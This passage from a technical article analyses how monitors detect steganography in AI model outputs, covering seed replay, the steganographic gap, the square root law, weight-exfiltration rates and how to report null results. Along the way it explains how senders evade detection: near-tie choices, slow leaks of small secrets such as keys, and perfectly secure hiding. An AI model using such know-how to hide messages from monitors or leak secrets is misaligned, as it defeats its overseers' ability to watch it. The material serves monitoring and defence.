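Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that statistical detection may have little value within Cachin's model. But that model gives the monitor only the text, and extra information can make the divergence positive again.

The sampling seed is the clearest example, since replay can catch even a sender who preserves the model's probabilities. Suppose the sender follows the table above but ignores the seed. Its word will differ from the one the seed prescribes 42 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7² − 0.3²). If rounding causes an honest server to differ 2 per cent of the time, each choice provides about 0.97 nats of evidence. A monitor that checks for these mismatches needs about 14 choices for a false-positive rate of one in a million, whereas a test of the text alone would never detect this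 sender.

A sender who knows the seed may still escape detection by keeping to near ties, as several senders did in the running test for stolen weights. No replay can detect a message that the model itself produces.

The receiver's behaviour is another source of evidence. Anwar and colleagues argue that people and models hide messages to achieve something, so a hidden message should change what the receiver does. They compare how much a text helps a receiver who can decode it with how much it helps a trusted "sentinel" of similar ability who can't, and call the difference the steganographic gap. Suppose a reasoning trace contains hidden hints for passing software tests. If it raises the receiver's pass rate from 40 to 70 per cent and the sentinel's from 40 to 45, the gap is 25 percentage points.

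In principle, this comparison can expose perfectly secure messages, because it doesn't depend on how the text looks. It requires a task on which the hidden information makes a measurable difference, and a receiver the monitor can observe. A service could run this test on a model that passes notes to itself, but not on a user who sends a text to a friend. Oxford Sparks' *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications* points to a more ordinary kind of evidence, warning users that someone could find a steganography app on their phone.

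### The square root law

When hiding is imperfect, evidence accumulates, and a sender who keeps hiding data at a constant rate will almost certainly be detected eventually. To keep the risk of detection below a fixed level, the sender must hide less per object as the number of objects grows. Ker conjectured in 2005 that the total safe payload grows only with the square root of the number of objects. He first proved a version of this law in 2006, for a payload spread over a batch of objects, and published it in 2007.

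Ker's later slides give a short proof for a simpler case that fits the word example. Suppose a text offers n independent choices between "quick" and "fast", and the simple hiding method uses m of them at random. The message adds about 0.2m to the expected number of times "fast" appears, while the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.46√n. If m grows faster than √n, the excess eventually becomes much larger than the chance variation, and simple counting is enough to detect the message.

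The other half of the proof has to cover every test, so it uses the divergence. Spread over all n choices, the message raises the probability of "fast" by only 0.2m/n. For small changes, the divergence per choice is proportional to the square of this rise, and the total is about

0.095 × m²/n

nats. If m grows more slowly than √n, the total shrinks towards zero and every test becomes unreliable.

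| Choices available | Choices used | Total evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.095 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.095 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 9.5 nats |

With 0.095 nats of evidence, no test can have a detection rate more than about 22 percentage points above its false-positive rate. If 100 times as many choices are available, the sender can use ten times as many of them at the same risk of detection. If the sender instead keeps using 1 in 100, the evidence grows a hundredfold.

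Words in real text depend on one another. In 2009, Ker and two colleagues extended the law to sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before it, and Ker conjectured that it holds more widely, as long as the dependence fades quickly with distance. Dependence between words can reach back over pages, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover text. Image detectors have followed the law in tests. Ker also found that the law holds only if the secret key's length is at least proportional to the payload's. A shorter key leaves so few possible hiding places that an accurate detector can exist even for payloads that would be safe under the law.

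The law does not apply to perfectly secure hiding. Wang and Moulin proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that, when symbols are independent, a perfectly secure method can carry a fixed amount of data per symbol, so the payload grows in proportion to the traffic. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that their method could hide 225 kilobytes in 30 seconds of synthetic speech. They probably meant kilobits, because by their own figures the speech model's random choices in that time amount to only about 250,000 bits. Even 225 kilobits could hold several hundred encryption keys.

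### Faster growth in experiments with images

Dworetzky and Fridrich measured how quickly the safe payload grew when the sender used a detector to decide how to divide it among pictures. They described the payload for n pictures as c × n^γ, where the square root law corresponds to γ = 0.5. The exponent had been about 0.85 in earlier work with up to 16,000 pictures, where the sender and the monitor used the same detector. With that exponent, 100 times as many pictures allow about 50 times the payload, compared with 10 times under the square root law.

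The 2025 experiments used batches of 16 to 4,096 pictures and four detectors. One detector, SRM, is an older design based on hand-chosen features, and the other three are neural networks. The table shows the exponents for the more cautious of two ways of dividing the payload.

| Monitor's detector | Sender used the same detector | Sender used one of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| SRM | 0.77 | 0.78 to 0.80 |
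| SRNet | 0.79 | 0.50 to 0.66 |
| EfficientNet B4 | 0.82 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| SE-ResNet18 | 0.85 | 0.66 to 0.83 |

The exponent generally fell when the sender and the monitor used different detectors. Dworetzky and Fridrich conclude that this happens even when the sender has the better detector, but that claim is too strong for the cautious sender, because the exponent rose slightly in the top row. With the more aggressive method, the exponent fell in every case, from between 0.72 and 0.76 to as little as 0.13 for a sender who relied on a weak detector and chose pictures that the monitor's detector scored as suspicious.

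The high exponents are consistent with Ker's theorem, which assumes that every use of the available space leaves some evidence. In these tests, a larger batch gives the sender more pictures whose scores barely change when data is hidden in them. Another detector might still detect that data, so Dworetzky and Fridrich advise the monitor to use a different detector from the sender's and keep it secret. A low exponent is still no reason to choose a weak detector, because the safe payload was about three times as large when both sides used SRM as when both used SRNet.

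These results are hard to apply to text. They concern greyscale pictures and one hiding method, and the researchers simulated the detector scores for the large batches. "Safe" meant that the average of the monitor's false-positive and miss rates was 20 per cent, which gives little indication of how the monitor would perform at the far lower false-positive rates that a large service needs. Some curves also bent at the largest batch sizes, so the exponents may not hold for larger ones. Model responses plausibly differ in how much they reveal, as pictures do, but the exponent for text is unknown.

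### Stolen weights and stolen passwords

A monitor forces a thief to choose between a high risk of detection and a slow leak. Slowing a leak protects a large file far better than a small one. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds at which a thief might steal a model's weights. A fast theft could finish before anyone can respond, for instance if 10,000 compromised servers each leaked a ten-thousandth of the file. A theft that takes days or weeks gives a security team time to act. One that takes months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having.

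Their example is a one-terabyte model whose theft would take about a day without checks and more than 200 days with them. With the checks, up to five gigabytes a day could still get out. A 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes, so at that rate it could be stolen in less than a thousandth of a second. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* likewise concludes that limiting an attacker to the low rates its test missed could slow the theft of weights but would not stop the theft of small secrets.

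If each hidden message in the invented service carries eight bits, a 256-bit key takes 32 messages. If they all go to one account in one day, the account's total for that day lies about 1 standard deviation above the clean average, and a monitor with a threshold of 3.72 standard deviations has only a 0.34 per cent chance of flagging it. If the sender then stops, waiting for more outputs won't help the monitor. Sending a terabyte would take a trillion such messages, or 274 years of the service's entire traffic.

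A service can therefore have good reason to believe that nobody is stealing its weights through its outputs, but almost no reason to believe that nobody has sent out a password. To protect small secrets, it has to rely more on keeping them away from the model and the server.

### What silence rules out

Suppose the monitor in the invented service pools two days of outputs and sets the account threshold at 3.63 standard deviations. It has an 80 per cent chance of catching an account like the guilty one, and it raises about 1.4 false alarms each time it tests all 10,000 accounts. Assume also that reviewers always recognise a guilty account once the monitor flags it. The monitor tests every account, and the reviewers confirm none of its alarms.

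With one guilty account, this would have happened 20 per cent of the time, with two 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2), and with three 0.8 per cent. The result therefore rules out two or more guilty accounts at 95 per cent confidence, but it can't rule out one.

If the monitor catches each guilty account with probability d, the absence of alarms rules out k guilty accounts with 95% confidence when (1 − d)^k is at most 0.05. The table applies this rule to several senders in the invented service, using the threshold of 3.72.

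| Sender | Chance of catching each account | Guilty accounts that silence rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 messages a day, pooled over three days | 96% | One or more |
| 100 messages a day, pooled over two days | 77% | Three or more |
| 100 messages a day, tested after one day | 29% | Nine or more |
| 32 messages on a single day | 0.34% | About 880 or more |
| Perfectly hidden messages, text alone | 0.01% | No number |

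In the last row, the chance of an alarm equals the false-positive rate. If all 10,000 accounts carried perfectly hidden messages, the monitor would raise as many alarms as if every account were clean. The fourth row is also too optimistic. A follow-up test on later outputs can't confirm a sender who has already stopped, so reviewers might dismiss even a true alarm.

The absence of alarms thus means something different for each hiding method. Provos and Honeyman's search of eBay found no hidden messages, which likewise limits only how common JPHide messages with guessable passwords could have been.

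The calculation also assumes that the monitor misses each account independently. If two senders use the same unfamiliar method, the monitor will probably miss both. Repeating the test has the same weakness. Suppose there is initially a 10 per cent chance that the service has a guilty account, and a tenth of guilty senders would use a method the monitor can't detect. The first silent test reduces the chance to about 3 per cent. Further silent tests can never reduce it below about 1.1 per cent, because an undetectable sender would never trigger an alarm.

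### Checking a sample of accounts

A service that can't check every account can examine a random sample. If a share g of accounts is guilty and the monitor catches each with probability d, the chance of finding none among n accounts is about (1 − dg)ⁿ. For 300 accounts and an 80 per cent detection rate, this chance falls to 5 per cent when g is about 1.24 per cent. At that 5 per cent level, finding no guilty accounts in the sample can't rule out about 124 among the 10,000, whereas finding none after checking every account can't rule out one.

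Even a monitor that caught every guilty account in the sample would lower the limit only to 1.0 per cent, because most guilty accounts would be outside the sample. A service worried about a single compromised account therefore learns little from checking 300 accounts and finding them all clean.

A sample can still be the better choice if it allows a much more thorough examination. Suppose the routine test catches only 1 per cent of accounts that use some subtle method. If it raises no alarms across all 10,000 accounts, that rules out 299 or more such accounts. If replay and clean controls would catch 80 per cent, applying them to 300 random accounts and finding nothing rules out 124 or more. The sample must be random, since accounts that volunteered or were easy to replay may not resemble the rest.

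If the sample does contain a guilty account, the service can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest rate at which a sample would still contain that few cases or fewer 5 per cent of the time. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* applies this bound to the rates of events on clean responses. One confirmed account among the 300 raises the limit from 1.2 to about 2 per cent.

### Reporting a null result

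"No hidden messages found" gives the reader no way to tell a strong result from a weak one. A more useful sentence has this form: "A monitor with a [detection rate] chance of catching [type of sender] checked [accounts and period] and confirmed no alarms. At 95 per cent confidence, this rules out [number] or more such accounts. It does not cover [methods]." The details behind the sentence could look like this for the invented service:

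| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Every output to all 10,000 accounts for two days; no missing scores |
| Test | Total score per account, with a threshold of 3.63 fixed in advance |
| Type of sender | Messages in 100 of an account's 1,000 daily outputs, each raising the score by 1 |
| Detection rate | 80 per cent for the whole process, including review |
| Alarms | One, which reviewers traced to an innocent cause; none unresolved |
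| Conclusion | At most one guilty account of this type, at 95 per cent confidence |
| Not covered | Fewer or fainter messages, messages spread over many accounts, perfectly secure methods |

The detection rate needs to be measured separately, using seeded messages of the stated type. If the whole process found 24 of 30 seeded messages, the true rate could be as low as 61 per cent. The absence of alarms would then rule out only four or more guilty accounts, instead of two or more.

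Unresolved alarms also weaken the conclusion, because they raise the upper limit on the number of guilty accounts by more than the number of alarms. If two alarms remain open and both might be true, the limit rises from one to five, since catching only two of five guilty accounts would be unsurprising at a detection rate of 80 per cent.
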